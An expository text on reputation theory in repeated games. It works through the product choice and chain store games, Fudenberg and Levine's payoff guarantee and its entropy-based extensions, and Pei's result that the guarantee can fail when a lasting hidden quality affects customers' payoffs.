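# Building a reputation for a fixed policy under private information and interdependent values

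## The repeated game and the payoff at stake

In game theory, a player's reputation is what others believe about it based on its past behavior. Reputation theory studies when a reputation is worth building. A shop would sell more if customers were sure that it never cut corners. A government would attract more investment if investors were sure that it would not raise their taxes after they had built their factories. A central bank's job would be easier if households were sure that it would not let inflation rise to increase output. Li and Pei (2021) list all three as standard applications in *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*. In each case, the player gains when others trust it, but can then gain more by breaking that trust. It would therefore willingly sign a contract that ruled out cheating. Often no such contract exists, and the question is whether the player can earn the same payoff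 by behaving in every period as the contract would have required.

### One firm and one customer

The product choice game is the smallest example that shows the problem. A firm chooses high or low effort, and at the same time a customer decides whether to trust the firm, say by buying. The payoffs below come from *Reputation Effects under Interdependent Values* (Pei, 2020) and are for a firm whose product everyone knows to be good. The firm's payoff is listed first.

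| | Customer trusts | Customer does not trust |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 1, 1 | −1, 0 |
| Low effort | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

The firm earns 1 more from low effort than from high effort, whatever the customer does. A customer who believes the firm will choose high effort with probability p expects p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 from trusting, so she trusts only if p is at least one half. She knows the firm's payoffs, so she expects low effort and stays away. Both get 0, although both would prefer the top left cell of the table.

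Now let the firm bind itself, in public, before the customer chooses. If it binds itself to high effort, she trusts and it earns 1. If it binds itself to low effort, she stays away and it earns 0. A policy is a rule of this kind for one period: an action, or a mapping from what the firm privately knows to an action. The commitment payoff of a policy is what it earns when observers respond optimally to it; where they are indifferent, the convention is to count the response that is worse for the firm. The policy with the highest commitment payoff is the Stackelberg policy, after the economist whose model of competition has one firm move first, and its payoff is the Stackelberg payoff. Here the policy is high effort and the payoff is 1. (A firm that could bind itself to a lottery, with high effort 51 times in 100, would earn 1.49, since the customer would still trust. The definition used for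 visible actions ranks pure actions only.)

The other end of the range is the minmax payoff, the lowest payoff to which observers can hold a firm that responds optimally to them. The worst customers can do to this firm is stay away, in which case it chooses low effort and gets 0. The amount at stake in each period is therefore the difference between 0 and 1.

### What repetition adds, and what it leaves open

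Suppose the firm stays in business indefinitely and meets a new customer in every period. The firm is the long-run player. The customers are observers, or short-run players: each sees the record of past effort, acts once, and does what is best for her in that period. (Pei notes that a large crowd of long-lived customers would behave the same way, provided that the firm and later customers see only the crowd's overall behaviour, because no single member could then affect what happens next.) The firm weighs the future by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, and its payoff is the discounted average

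(1 − δ) × (u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …),

where uₜ is what it earns in period t. The factor 1 − δ keeps the scale of the table: a firm that earns 1 in every period has an average of 1. With δ = 0.9 the first ten periods carry about 65 per cent of the total weight, and with δ = 0.99 about 10 per cent. A patient firm is one with δ close to 1, for which a bad start costs little.

Repetition can give the firm a reason to exert high effort. If customers trust the firm as long as its record contains only high effort, and stay away for good after one lapse, a firm that keeps working earns 1 each period. A firm that lapses earns 2 once and 0 afterwards, which averages 2(1 − δ), so working is at least as good whenever δ is at least one half. The strategies then form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each side is doing the best it can against the other.

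In another equilibrium, every customer stays away whatever the record shows, and the firm never works. No customer wants to trust a firm that will shirk, and a period of high effort would lower the firm's payoff by 1 without attracting any customers. The firm gets 0, however patient it is. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) contains the same bad equilibrium for a wider class of games. Other equilibria give the firm intermediate payoffs. For example, if customers stay away for the first 69 periods and start trusting the firm only then, a firm with δ = 0.99 averages about 0.5.

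Folk theorems show that almost any payoff is possible in a repeated game. In the version by Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), as Li and Pei restate it, a patient player facing short-run opponents can get any payoff from its minmax payoff up to a ceiling. In the product choice game, the ceiling is 1. Customers trust the firm only when high effort is at least as likely as not, so the firm must be willing to work in any period when they trust it, and its payoff in a period of work is never more than 1. The firm can therefore get any payoff from its minmax payoff of 0 up to 1, and more patience does not narrow this range.

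Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, use the term "interpretive approach" for saying that the firm in the good equilibrium has a reputation and is protecting it. They point out that the word "reputation" adds nothing to the analysis. After a thousand periods of high effort, the remaining game is identical to the original one, so its structure gives customer 1,001 no more reason to expect high effort than customer 1 had. She expects high effort because it is part of this equilibrium, and the game has many other equilibria.

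### The chain store and a small doubt

*The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974) describes a monopolist, a chain store, that faces a series of possible competitors. In the version in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982), the competitors decide one after another whether to enter. A competitor that stays out gets 0, and the monopolist gets a > 1. If the competitor enters and the monopolist acquiesces, the competitor gets b, where 0 < b < 1, and the monopolist gets 0. If the monopolist fights instead, the competitor gets b − 1 and the monopolist gets −1.

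In the last market, the monopolist has no later entrants to deter, so it acquiesces, and the last competitor, knowing this, enters. Fighting in the market before it cannot change what happens in the last one, so the monopolist acquiesces there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier market, so every competitor enters and the monopolist never fights. By this reasoning, even an entrant who had watched the chain fight a hundred times would expect it to acquiesce. Yet it seems sensible to fight the first few entrants to deter the rest. Selten wrote of a "disturbing disagreement" between plausible behaviour and theory, and looked for the explanation in the limits of human rationality.

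Two papers in one 1982 issue of the *Journal of Economic Theory* kept the players rational and changed what the entrants know. In Kreps and Wilson's model, entrants think there is a small probability that the monopolist is "strong", meaning that it gains from fighting. A weak monopolist then has a reason to fight early, because acquiescing once would reveal that it is weak. If entrants initially put the probability of a strong monopolist at one in ten, and b is one half, nobody enters until three markets are left, whether there were ten markets or ten thousand at the start.

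Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, took a slightly different approach. Entrants cannot quite rule out that the firm simply follows a rule, such as always fighting or always sharing the market. Without that doubt, they remark, past behaviour is "utterly irrelevant in forecasting future behavior". The two approaches are closer than they look because, as Mailath and Samuelson observe, one can turn a rule-follower into a payoff maximiser by giving it a payoff of 1 whenever it follows the rule and 0 otherwise.

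However, the prediction seemed to depend on which unusual type the theorist added to the model. Wolitzky (2024) points out in his lecture notes, *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, that a small chance of a monopolist who always accommodates would change nothing. Fudenberg and Levine resolved this in 1989 for games without a last period. They found a lower bound on the long-run player's payoff without describing every equilibrium. The bound holds with many suspected types, as long as one of them follows the Stackelberg policy. In the product choice game, a sufficiently patient firm gets at least about 1 in every equilibrium, essentially because customers cannot keep being surprised by high effort forever.

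### Types, beliefs and the meaning of "secure"

A type is a possible version of the long-run player, and only that player knows which type it is. The strategic type chooses actions to maximise its discounted payoff. A commitment type follows one policy in every period, regardless of its payoff. Customers begin with a prior, a probability for each type, and revise it by Bayes' rule as the record grows.

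Suppose customers start with a 10 per cent chance that the firm is committed to high effort, and expect a strategic firm to work with probability one quarter in the first period. They then expect high effort with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.325, which is too low for the first customer to trust the firm. If the firm works anyway, the probability of the commitment type rises to 0.1/0.325, or about 31 per cent. If it shirks, the probability drops to zero and stays there. Customers then know that they face a strategic firm, so the folk theorem applies again and, as Pei notes, the firm's payoff from then on could be anything from 0 to 1.

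In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, the strategic firm maximises its discounted payoff given how customers respond to each record. Each customer maximises her own payoff given her beliefs about the firm's type and about what each type does, and those beliefs follow Bayes' rule at every record that can arise. Kreps and Wilson use a stricter concept, sequential equilibrium, which also requires sensible behaviour after events that have zero probability in equilibrium. A result that covers all Nash equilibria therefore covers all sequential equilibria.

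A player secures a payoff if, in the limit as δ approaches 1, the player gets at least that payoff in every equilibrium. Requiring this of every equilibrium matters because the trigger strategy above already lets the firm earn 1 in some equilibrium, without any types. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* uses "secure" in this sense, and its long-run player secures a payoff simply by taking the same action in every period.

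A reputation result guarantees the firm a payoff but gives any particular customer a much weaker assurance about its conduct. The firm could always imitate the commitment type, so whatever else it does must earn it about as much, but its conduct can still vary a good deal. Li and Pei derive a formula for the lowest discounted share of periods in which a patient strategic player takes its Stackelberg action in any equilibrium. For the payoffs in the table, that share is one third. In two thirds of the periods, customers trust a firm that works half the time, which earns it 1.5. In the remaining third, they stay away and the firm shirks, earning nothing. Its average payoff is 1, the same as for a firm that always works.

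### Three things that go by the name of commitment

A binding promise changes the firm's options or its payoffs. For example, if a contract imposed a penalty above 1 for low effort, shirking on a trusting customer would give the firm less than 2 − 1 = 1, so the firm would rather work. The customer only needs to know that someone will enforce the penalty, and doesn't need to know anything about the firm's character or past. This case defines the commitment payoff, but reputation theorems do not assume that anyone can make such a promise.

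A public announcement that binds nobody does not change the payoffs. The firm may declare that it will always work hard, but once the customer trusts it, low effort still gives it a payoff of 2, against 1 for high effort. Milgrom and Roberts raise this objection against older theories of entry deterrence, which rested on an incumbent's threat to fight. If the entrant came in anyway, the incumbent would usually prefer to share the market. People could still use an announcement to settle on one equilibrium rather than another, or to learn which policy to look for in the record, but the announcement does not by itself give them a reason to believe it.

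The theorems concern the probability that observers assign to a commitment type. They bound the payoff of the strategic firm, which has promised nothing and could shirk tomorrow, and profits because customers cannot rule out that it is the commitment type. That probability can be small but must be above zero, and the smaller it is, the more patience the guarantee requires. An enforceable contract works without this belief about types. An announcement helps to build a reputation only to the extent that people think a player who announces a policy may be one who would keep to it at a loss.

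### Whether observers care about more than conduct

The long-run player may also know a fact, called the state, that observers do not. The state can stay fixed for the whole game or change from period to period, but the important distinction is whether it directly affects the observers' payoffs.

Under private values, the informed player's private information does not directly affect the other players' payoffs. A window cleaner knows how much he dislikes ladders and his customers do not, but his dislike matters to them only because it affects how well he cleans their windows. The chain store's entrants likewise care only about whether the monopolist will fight, not about his reasons.

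Under interdependent values, the state affects the observers' payoffs as well as the long-run player's. Wolitzky's example is a restaurant that is worth visiting only if the cook is both talented and hard-working. Years of visible hard work may persuade diners that the cook will keep working hard but still leave them unsure about the cook's talent. Fudenberg and Levine proved their guarantee for private values, and Pei showed that it can fail with interdependent values.

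### Questions to answer before claiming that a reputation will pay

1. What would a binding promise to follow the policy earn, and how far is that above the minmax payoff? If the two are close, there is little to build a reputation for.
2. Do observers attach any probability at all to a type that follows this policy at a loss?
3. Does their best response to the policy depend on a state that only the long-run player knows? If so, does that state last, or does nature draw it afresh each period?
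4. If the policy is a rule for acting on private information, can observers tell it apart from other rules that produce the same visible conduct?
5. Which other fixed policies do they suspect, and how strongly?
6. What do observers see: the conduct itself, a noisy sign of it, the last few periods, or only what the long-run player chooses to show?
7. Does each observer act only once? Someone who stays in the game has a future of their own to protect, and Wolitzky describes cases in which two equally patient players both want the same outcome and still fail to reach it.
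8. How patient is the long-run player, and does the reputation last? The guarantee covers the payoff as counted from the first period, and under noisy observation a reputation can bring in that payoff and later wear away.

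## Computing the guarantee when observers care only about conduct

Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved their guarantee for the case in which customers care only about the firm's effort and can see all of its past effort. In Li and Pei's version, for any given prior probability of the commitment type and any margin of error, however small, a sufficiently patient firm earns at least its Stackelberg payoff minus that margin in every equilibrium. The proof is short and shows how much patience is enough.

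### Counting the refusals

Suppose customers in the product choice game start with a belief of 1 per cent that the firm is committed to high effort. If the strategic firm drops its equilibrium strategy and works hard in every period, how many customers can refuse to trust it?

A customer refuses only if she thinks the probability of high effort is at most one half. The committed type always exerts high effort. When high effort is observed, Bayes' rule divides the probability that the firm is committed by the probability she assigned to high effort, so each refusal followed by high effort at least doubles it. In periods when customers trust the firm, the probability may rise by less, but it never falls while the firm keeps exerting high effort. Six refusals raise it from 1 per cent to at least 64 per cent. A seventh would raise it to at least 128 per cent, which is impossible, so at most six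 customers ever refuse.

Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, writes the whole history as one fraction. After high effort in periods 0 to t, the probability of the commitment type is

μ / (p₀ × p₁ × … × pₜ),

where μ is the prior and pₛ is the chance that the customer in period s gave to high effort. The fraction cannot exceed 1, so the number of customers whose pₛ was one half or less is at most log μ / log ½, or 6.6 when μ is 0.01.

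The firm earns −1 when it works and a customer refuses, and 1 when she trusts it. Refusals cost most if they all come at the start, because early periods carry the most weight. Working in every period therefore earns at least

−(1 − δ⁶) + δ⁶ = 2δ⁶ − 1.

In equilibrium the firm cannot gain by switching strategies, so its equilibrium payoff is at least this high. This lower bound is about 0.88 at δ = 0.99 but only 0.06 at δ = 0.9.

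The same argument works in any game with finitely many actions, because there is always some probability q below 1 such that observers who expect an action with at least that probability respond as if they were certain of it. The number of bad responses is then at most K = log μ / log q, and the long-run player gets at least (1 − δᴷ) times its worst payoff plus δᴷ times the commitment payoff. The guarantee is weaker when q is higher. If a trusting customer lost nine times as much from low effort as she gained from high effort, she would need to be 90 per cent sure of high effort before trusting. Up to 43 customers could then refuse, and the guarantee at δ = 0.99 would drop from 0.88 to 0.30.

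The proof uses private values only to ensure that a customer's response depends on how likely she thinks high effort is, and not on anything else about the firm, such as the hidden quality of its product.

The firm can earn customers' trust without convincing them that it is the committed type. In one equilibrium the strategic firm also works in every period. Customers then learn nothing about the firm's type from the record, so their probability that it is committed stays at 1 per cent forever, yet they all trust it. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 1*, lists the idea that a strategic player can usually persuade observers that it is committed as a common misunderstanding. Customers cannot expect their belief to rise on average, and the first customer must put the chance that it ever climbs from 1 to 64 per cent at no more than one in 64.

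Wolitzky notes that the result holds even if customers are wrong about what the strategic firm would do, as long as they respond optimally to some conjecture about it and the firm responds optimally to them. Customers' suspicions that the firm is some other type can affect the timing of refusals, but the maximum number of refusals depends only on the prior probability of the type that the firm imitates.

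### How much the prior and patience matter

The table applies the bound to four priors. Where the formula gives a negative number, the entry is 0, the firm's minmax payoff.

| Prior on the committed type | Most refusals | Guarantee at δ = 0.9 | At δ = 0.99 | At δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 0.46 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 6 | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| One in a million | 19 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.96 |

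Lowering the prior from 1 per cent to one in a million adds only 13 refusals, because each refusal doubles the belief. As Wolitzky puts it, the shortfall from the commitment payoff is proportional to (1 − δ) times the logarithm of the prior, so the guarantee can be close to the commitment payoff even when the prior is much smaller than 1 − δ. A low δ is harder to offset than a small prior. With a prior of 1 per cent, the guarantee is worth nothing unless δ is above 0.89. For any fixed δ, though, the guarantee disappears as the prior goes to zero.

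The discount factor δ is per observer, not per year. A firm that discounts the future by 5 per cent a year and meets one customer a year has δ = 0.95 and a guarantee of 0.47. If it meets a new customer every day, six refusals take less than a week and the guarantee rises to 0.998.

All of this assumes that the firm survives the refusals. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) points to games in which observers' actions can end the relationship, for example when a successful currency attack topples a central bank that was trying to build a reputation. Play may then stop before the long-run player gets through the bad periods. If each refusal had a one in three chance of closing the firm, the firm would survive six refusals only about 9 per cent of the time.

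### Noisy records

Now suppose that customers never see effort, only one review for each past period. The review is good with probability 0.8 after high effort and 0.6 after low effort. The doubling argument then fails, because a good review no longer doubles the belief in the committed type, and a bad one lowers it even if the firm exerted high effort, as the committed type would.

Fudenberg and Levine (1992), in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed*, extended the guarantee to this case with the theory of martingales, which are random quantities that do not drift up or down on average. Gossner (2011), in *Simple bounds on the value of a reputation*, later used relative entropy to derive explicit bounds. Relative entropy measures how wrong a forecast is. If p is the true distribution of a signal and q is the forecast, it is

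d(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log[p(x)/q(x)],

summed over the possible signals x, with natural logarithms. It is zero when the forecast is right. If reviews are good 80 per cent of the time and a customer forecasts 70 per cent, it is 0.8 log(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.3), or about 0.026. In a long run of independent reviews, this is the average amount per review by which the evidence favours the true distribution over the forecast.

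Pei (2021) sets out the proof in *Lecture 2*. Customers' forecast of the whole record is an average over the firm's possible types, with weight μ on the committed type. They therefore give any sequence of reviews at least μ times its probability under the committed type, so the relative entropy of the entire record is at most −log μ when the firm imitates that type. This bound is 4.6 when μ is 1 per cent.

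The chain rule for relative entropy then splits this total into one term for each period, namely the expected error of that period's forecast given the record so far. So 4.6 is a budget that has to cover all of the customers' forecasting errors, over an infinite future. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in probability, implies that a forecast that is off by η or more uses up at least η²/2 of the budget. The expected number of such periods is therefore at most

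−2 log μ / η².

Luo and Wolitzky (2025) use this form of the bound in *Marginal Reputation* and say it is essentially Gossner's. With a prior of 1 per cent and η = 0.1, the bound is about 921 periods.

In the example, a customer who refuses thinks the chance of high effort is at most one half, so she forecasts a good review with probability at most 0.7. If the firm is exerting high effort, her forecast is too low by at least 0.1. The expected number of refusals is therefore at most 921, compared with six when effort was visible.

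This number is larger than necessary because Pinsker's inequality is very loose here. Each refusal contributes at least 0.026 of relative entropy, so the expected number of refusals is at most 179. Gossner's approach, as Pei presents it, measures error in relative entropy throughout and bounds its discounted average by −(1 − δ) log μ, which is 0.0046 at δ = 0.999. Refusals then account for at most 18 per cent of the discounted weight, and the firm gets at least 1 − 2 × 0.18 = 0.64. Assuming that all 921 refusals come at the start would have given no guarantee. At δ = 0.99 neither calculation gives one, although the firm could count on 0.88 if its effort were visible.

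### Policies that look the same

Customers can forecast reviews correctly without forecasting effort correctly. Pei considers the extreme case in which reviews have the same distribution whatever the firm does. Customers then forecast reviews correctly from the first day but never learn anything from them. The strategic firm has no reason to work, so if the committed type is unlikely, customers stay away.

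Fudenberg and Levine compute the guarantee using confirmed best responses. A response by observers is a 0-confirmed best response to a policy if it is optimal against some policy that, given that response, would produce the same distribution of signals. An η-confirmed best response allows the two distributions to differ by up to η. In Luo and Wolitzky's restatement of the 1992 theorem, a patient long-run player secures what its policy earns against the worst 0-confirmed best response. If no other policy produces the same distribution of signals, every 0-confirmed best response is a best response to the player's actual policy, so the player secures the full commitment payoff.

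Even if each action has its own distribution of signals, a mixture of actions can produce the same distribution as another action. Suppose the firm can also flatter reviewers, which always produces a good review but is worth as little to customers as low effort. A firm that flatters half the time and shirks half the time gets good reviews 80 per cent of the time, just like a firm that always works. A customer who suspects that mixture can refuse forever without her forecasts ever being wrong. The usual condition for ruling this out is that the actions' signal distributions are linearly independent, so that no mixture of some actions can reproduce another's distribution.

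Observers' actions can also affect what they see. Fudenberg and Levine noted in the 1989 paper that their result needs changing when the players do not move simultaneously, because different strategies may then look the same. Suppose that the firm exerts effort only after a customer has bought. If she refuses, nobody learns what the firm would have done, so refusing is a 0-confirmed best response to high effort and the guarantee falls to 0. This problem does not arise in the chain-store game, because an entrant who wrongly expects the monopolist to acquiesce enters, and later entrants see the fight that follows, which is evidence against that expectation.

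A low guarantee does not always mean a low payoff. Luo and Wolitzky show that the bound is much too low for some policies that depend on private signals, because the long-run player would not want to follow the other policies that look the same to observers. But Pei reports that Ely and Välimäki (2003) found a game in which every equilibrium gives the long-run player only the trivial lower bound.

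### Mixed policies and the upper bound

The theorem for noisy observation also covers commitment to a lottery over actions, since each visible action is then a noisy signal of the lottery. In the product choice game, a firm known to choose high effort with probability just over one half would earn almost 1.5 per period. If customers think the firm might be a type that does this, the strategic firm can imitate that type, and a period of low effort no longer reveals that the firm is strategic.

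However, customers take a long time to distinguish a firm that works 51 per cent of the time from one that works 50 per cent of the time. The next table applies the relative entropy bound to visible effort, again with a prior of 1 per cent on the type in question. The last row uses the exact count of six.

| Share of periods with high effort | Payoff once trusted | Most refusals expected | Guarantee at δ = 0.99 | At δ = 0.999 | At δ = 0.9999 |
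|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.49 | about 23,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.40 | 229 | 0 | 0.94 | 1.35 |
| 75% | 1.25 | 35 | 0.55 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 6 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Of these four policies, always working has the best guarantee at δ = 0.99, working three quarters of the time at δ = 0.999, and working 60 per cent of the time at δ = 0.9999. Ranking policies by Stackelberg payoff counts what they earn once observers know them, but leaves out what the firm loses before then. A firm with limited patience may do better with a policy that customers can recognise quickly.

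The same method gives an upper bound on the firm's payoff when applied to the strategic type itself. If customers give that type a probability of 99 per cent, the total error in their forecasts of its conduct is at most −log 0.99, or about 0.01. A customer who trusts a firm that is certain to shirk makes an error of at least log 2, or about 0.69, so in any equilibrium the expected number of periods in which this happens is at most about 1/70. The firm therefore cannot rely on fooling its customers, and if they forecast its conduct well, it can earn no more than 1.5.

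Fudenberg and Levine showed in 1992 that if signals identify the firm's policy, the lower and upper bounds both converge to the Stackelberg payoff, with lotteries allowed, for almost all payoff functions. The lower bound converges only if observers give positive probability to types whose policies are close to the best lottery. A sufficiently patient firm then earns close to 1.5 in every equilibrium. Pei remarks that this result does not come from selecting among equilibria of the original game, in which the firm earns at most 1.

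### Observers who see only a few periods

Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, studied a leader whose followers see only N random draws from its lottery. The followers are certain the leader is sticking to some fixed lottery, and they respond to the frequencies they have seen. The model has no types and the leader cannot cheat, so any loss comes only from sampling error.

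In the product choice game the loss is large. Suppose the firm works exactly half the time and each customer sees an odd number N of past periods. Half of the customers will have seen more low effort than high, and they stay away. The firm then averages ½ × 1.5 + ½ × (−0.5) = 0.5, however large N is. If customers see 25 periods and the firm works 70 per cent of the time, fewer than 2 per cent of them stay away and it earns about 1.26. If they see 101 periods, the firm can work only 60 per cent of the time and earn about 1.36.

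Muthukumar and Sahai prove that this is typical. In games where the leader has two actions, if the Stackelberg policy randomizes between them and the leader's payoff jumps at that policy, the loss does not vanish as N grows. The best lottery usually leaves followers exactly indifferent, because the leader has pushed it as far as they will tolerate, so even a tiny sampling error can change their response. The leader can fix this by moving the policy slightly inside the region where followers respond well, and moving it less as N grows. The payoff then approaches the Stackelberg payoff, provided that N is large relative to the number of dimensions of the leader's policy. In simulations of random security games with five targets, the exact Stackelberg lottery did poorly on average. The adjusted lottery did much better, and its shortfall shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√N.

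Sampling error can also help the leader. In a zero-sum game, the followers' best response is already the worst one for the leader, so their mistakes can only raise its payoff. In one of the paper's examples, the leader gets a payoff of 3/4 against a follower who sees a single draw, compared with 1/2 against a fully informed one. But in general the possible gain over the Stackelberg payoff also shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N, so a leader gains little in the long run from a policy that is hard to infer.

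When the Stackelberg policy is a single action, Muthukumar and Sahai find no reason to adjust it, because their followers form the same estimate after three periods of high effort as after 300. That conclusion depends on the followers being certain that the policy is fixed. A customer who initially saw only a 1 per cent chance that the firm was committed may still refuse to buy after three periods of high effort.

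## When a lasting hidden state defeats the reputation

So far, a customer who expected high effort always wanted to trust the firm. That stops being true if some firms sell products that are bad no matter how hard those firms work.

### Adding a low-quality firm

Pei keeps the product choice game's original payoffs for a high-quality firm and adds the following payoffs for a low-quality firm. The firm's payoff is again listed first.

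| Low quality | Customer trusts | Customer does not trust |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 1 − η, −1 | −1 − η, 0 |
| Low effort | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |

High effort costs the high-quality firm 1 and the low-quality firm 1 + η, where η lies between −1 and 1, so effort may cost the low-quality firm less or more. High effort reduces the customer's loss from buying the low-quality product from 2 to 1, but she would still rather not buy. The best response to high effort therefore depends on quality, and the results in this section rely on that. If high effort made the low-quality product even slightly worth buying, customers would want to buy from a high-effort firm of either quality, and Fudenberg and Levine's guarantee would still hold.

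The state is quality, which stays the same for the whole game. Customers see all past effort but not earlier customers' payoffs, so they can learn about quality only from the firm's conduct.

Pei's example is an American toy company that designs its own toys and has suppliers in developing countries make them. Parents can judge the design but can't see lead in the paint, and most exposed children show no immediate symptoms. Parents rarely get safety information from other sources, and it comes late. Pei cites Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, who counted between 30 and 38 toy recalls a year from 2004 to 2006 and 82 in 2007. Of the recalled toys, 78 per cent were no longer actively on sale.

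To win trust, a high-quality firm must convince customers both that it will work hard and that its product is good. High effort is evidence that it will keep working hard, but it is evidence of quality only if customers expect high-quality firms to work hard more often than low-quality firms. If they think that low-quality firms usually work hard and high-quality firms usually don't, high effort makes them more pessimistic about the product. Low effort would make them more optimistic about the product but convince them that the firm won't work hard.

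The chain store can have the same problem. In a 2018 working paper, Pei considers an incumbent that knows how sensitive buyers are to price, which affects what an entrant would earn. If the incumbent fights, an entrant loses 1 in one state but gains 1 in the other. If entrants believe that incumbents are more likely to fight in the second state, a record of fighting can encourage them to enter.

### An equilibrium in which effort is bad news

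Pei constructs an equilibrium for a market in which customers initially believe that quality is high with probability 99 per cent. Effort costs the low-quality firm no more than the high-quality one, so η is at most 0. A committed firm always works if its quality is high and always shirks if its quality is low. Suppose one firm in a thousand is committed at each quality level. Then 100,000 possible firms divide as follows.

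| Type of firm | Number | Number that work in the first period |
|---|---|---|
| High quality, committed to high effort | 99 | 99 |
| High quality, strategic | 98,901 | 900 |
| Low quality, strategic | 999 | 999 |
| Low quality, committed to low effort | 1 | 0 |

In the first period, a strategic low-quality firm always works, while a strategic high-quality firm works with probability 0.91 per cent. A strategic firm that worked in the first period keeps working, and one that has ever shirked keeps shirking. The first customer stays away. If the firm has always worked, each later customer trusts it with probability 1/(2δ). Otherwise, the customer stays away.

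The customers are responding optimally. The first one sees only a 2 per cent chance of high effort, so she does better by staying away. Later customers who see a clean record know it comes from one of 1,998 firms, of which 999 have high quality. Their expected payoff from trusting is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0, the same as from staying away, so they are willing to randomise. All 1,998 firms keep working, so customers learn nothing new from further effort, and their belief that the firm has high quality stays at one half forever.

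Customers who see low effort in the first period are almost certain that the product is good, because 98,001 of the 98,002 firms that shirk have high quality. But they expect the firm to keep shirking, so they stay away too.

For a high-quality firm that always works, the payoff is:

1. In the first period the customer stays away, and the firm gets −1. This period has weight 1 − δ.
2. In each later period the firm expects 1/(2δ) × 1 + (1 − 1/(2δ)) × (−1) = 1/δ − 1. These periods have a total weight of δ.
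3. The discounted average is −(1 − δ) + δ(1/δ − 1) = −(1 − δ) + (1 − δ) = 0.

At δ = 0.99, later customers trust the firm 50.5 per cent of the time. The firm earns about 0.01 per period from them, which over the whole future is just enough to make up for its loss in the first period.

Shirking from the start also earns 0, so the firm is willing to randomise in the first period. If it first shirks later, it gets 2 with probability 1/(2δ) in that period and nothing afterwards. That is worth (1 − δ)/δ, the same as it would earn from then on by continuing to work. The strategic high-quality firm therefore has no profitable deviation and earns 0, even though its commitment payoff is 1.

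The low-quality firm faces the same customers but pays η more whenever it works, so always working earns it −η. When η is at most 0, this is at least as good as shirking, which earns 0. If η is −0.5, for example, the low-quality firm earns 0.5 and the high-quality firm earns 0. If η is above 0, the low-quality firm would rather shirk, so this equilibrium no longer exists.

If customers had known that quality was high, the same prior on the committed type would have guaranteed the firm a payoff of about 0.83 at δ = 0.99. That guarantee depends on a limit on the number of times customers refuse. The limit fails here because customers who see a clean record expect high effort with certainty and still refuse almost half the time. Their belief that the firm is committed rises from 0.1 per cent to about 5 per cent after the first period and then stays there, so there can be any number of refusals.

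### What Pei's theorem claims

Pei's Theorem 1 applies to any finite game of this kind in which observers have a single best response to each action in each state. It considers an action to which the long-run player might be committed, and a state in which observers' best response to that action differs from their best response to it in some other state. For some payoffs of the long-run player, if commitment types are rare enough, there is an equilibrium in which a patient strategic player in the first state gets strictly less than its commitment payoff, and the gap does not close as the player becomes more patient.

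The theorem holds even if observers are nearly sure that the state is favourable. In the example, customers begin 99 per cent sure that quality is high. That confidence does not help a firm that works, because they also believe that nearly all strategic high-quality firms shirk.

The theorem shows only that the guarantee fails for some payoff functions. In the general proof, Pei uses an artificial one, under which the long-run player earns 1 if the state, its action and the observers' response are all the intended ones, and 0 otherwise. Strategic players in the other states then earn 0 whatever they do, so they are willing to follow any strategy the proof assigns them. The product choice game is more convincing because its payoffs look like those of an ordinary business. Even there, the equilibrium requires that effort cost the low-quality firm no more than the high-quality one.

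The theorem also allows good equilibria. With the same 100,000 firms, there is one in which all strategic firms work and customers trust any firm with a clean record. High quality is so common that trusting is worth about 0.98 to a customer, and a strategic high-quality firm earns 1. But the firm is no longer assured of earning about 1 in every equilibrium. Even in a bad equilibrium, the player may lose only part of its commitment payoff. The one in the general proof gives the player about half.

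This failure differs from the one Ely and Välimäki found, in which observers can cut off information by refusing to take part. Here customers see the firm's effort whether or not they buy, and the reputation fails because of what they infer from that effort.

### The likelihood-ratio test

How rare do commitment types have to be for the guarantee to fail? Pei's Theorem 1′ answers this by comparing the probability of each strategic type with that of the commitment type. For a strategic player in state θ and a commitment to action a*, the likelihood ratio is

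λ(θ) = (probability of the strategic type in state θ) / (probability of the type committed to a*).

Suppose observers face the commitment type together with some fraction, from none to all, of each strategic type, and all of them take action a*. If the desired response is strictly best for observers whatever those fractions are, a patient player secures its commitment payoff for every payoff function. If another response is strictly better for some fractions, the guarantee fails for at least one payoff function. The theorem does not settle the remaining case, where the desired response ties with another for some fractions but is never worse.

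In the product choice game, a customer gains 1 from trusting a hard-working high-quality firm and loses 1 from trusting a hard-working low-quality one. The committed high-effort firm has high quality. In the worst case for trust, every strategic low-quality firm works and no strategic high-quality firm does. Even then, trusting is strictly best if 1 − λ > 0, where λ is the likelihood ratio of the strategic low-quality type to the committed type. The guarantee therefore holds for every payoff function of the firm if the committed type is more likely than the strategic low-quality type.

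The other types do not matter. Customers would be more willing to trust if strategic high-quality firms worked, but in the worst equilibrium those firms shirk. Customers rule out the type committed to low effort the first time they see high effort.

Suppose the committed high-effort type has probability 2 per cent, the strategic low-quality type 1 per cent, and the strategic high-quality type 97 per cent. The ratio is one half, so the firm passes the test. Pei's proof then limits the number of refusals, as Fudenberg and Levine's did, but counts them differently. A customer refuses a firm with a clean record only if the strategic firms about to shirk for the first time make up at least 2 − 1 = 1 percentage point of the initial probability. Strategic firms make up 98 points in total, so there can be at most 98 refusals.

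A closer count for this game gives a much smaller maximum of seven refusals. Strategic high-quality firms that keep working make trust more attractive, so at least half of those that have not yet shirked must do so at each refusal. At δ = 0.99, the high-quality firm therefore gets at least 2 × 0.99⁷ − 1, or about 0.86.

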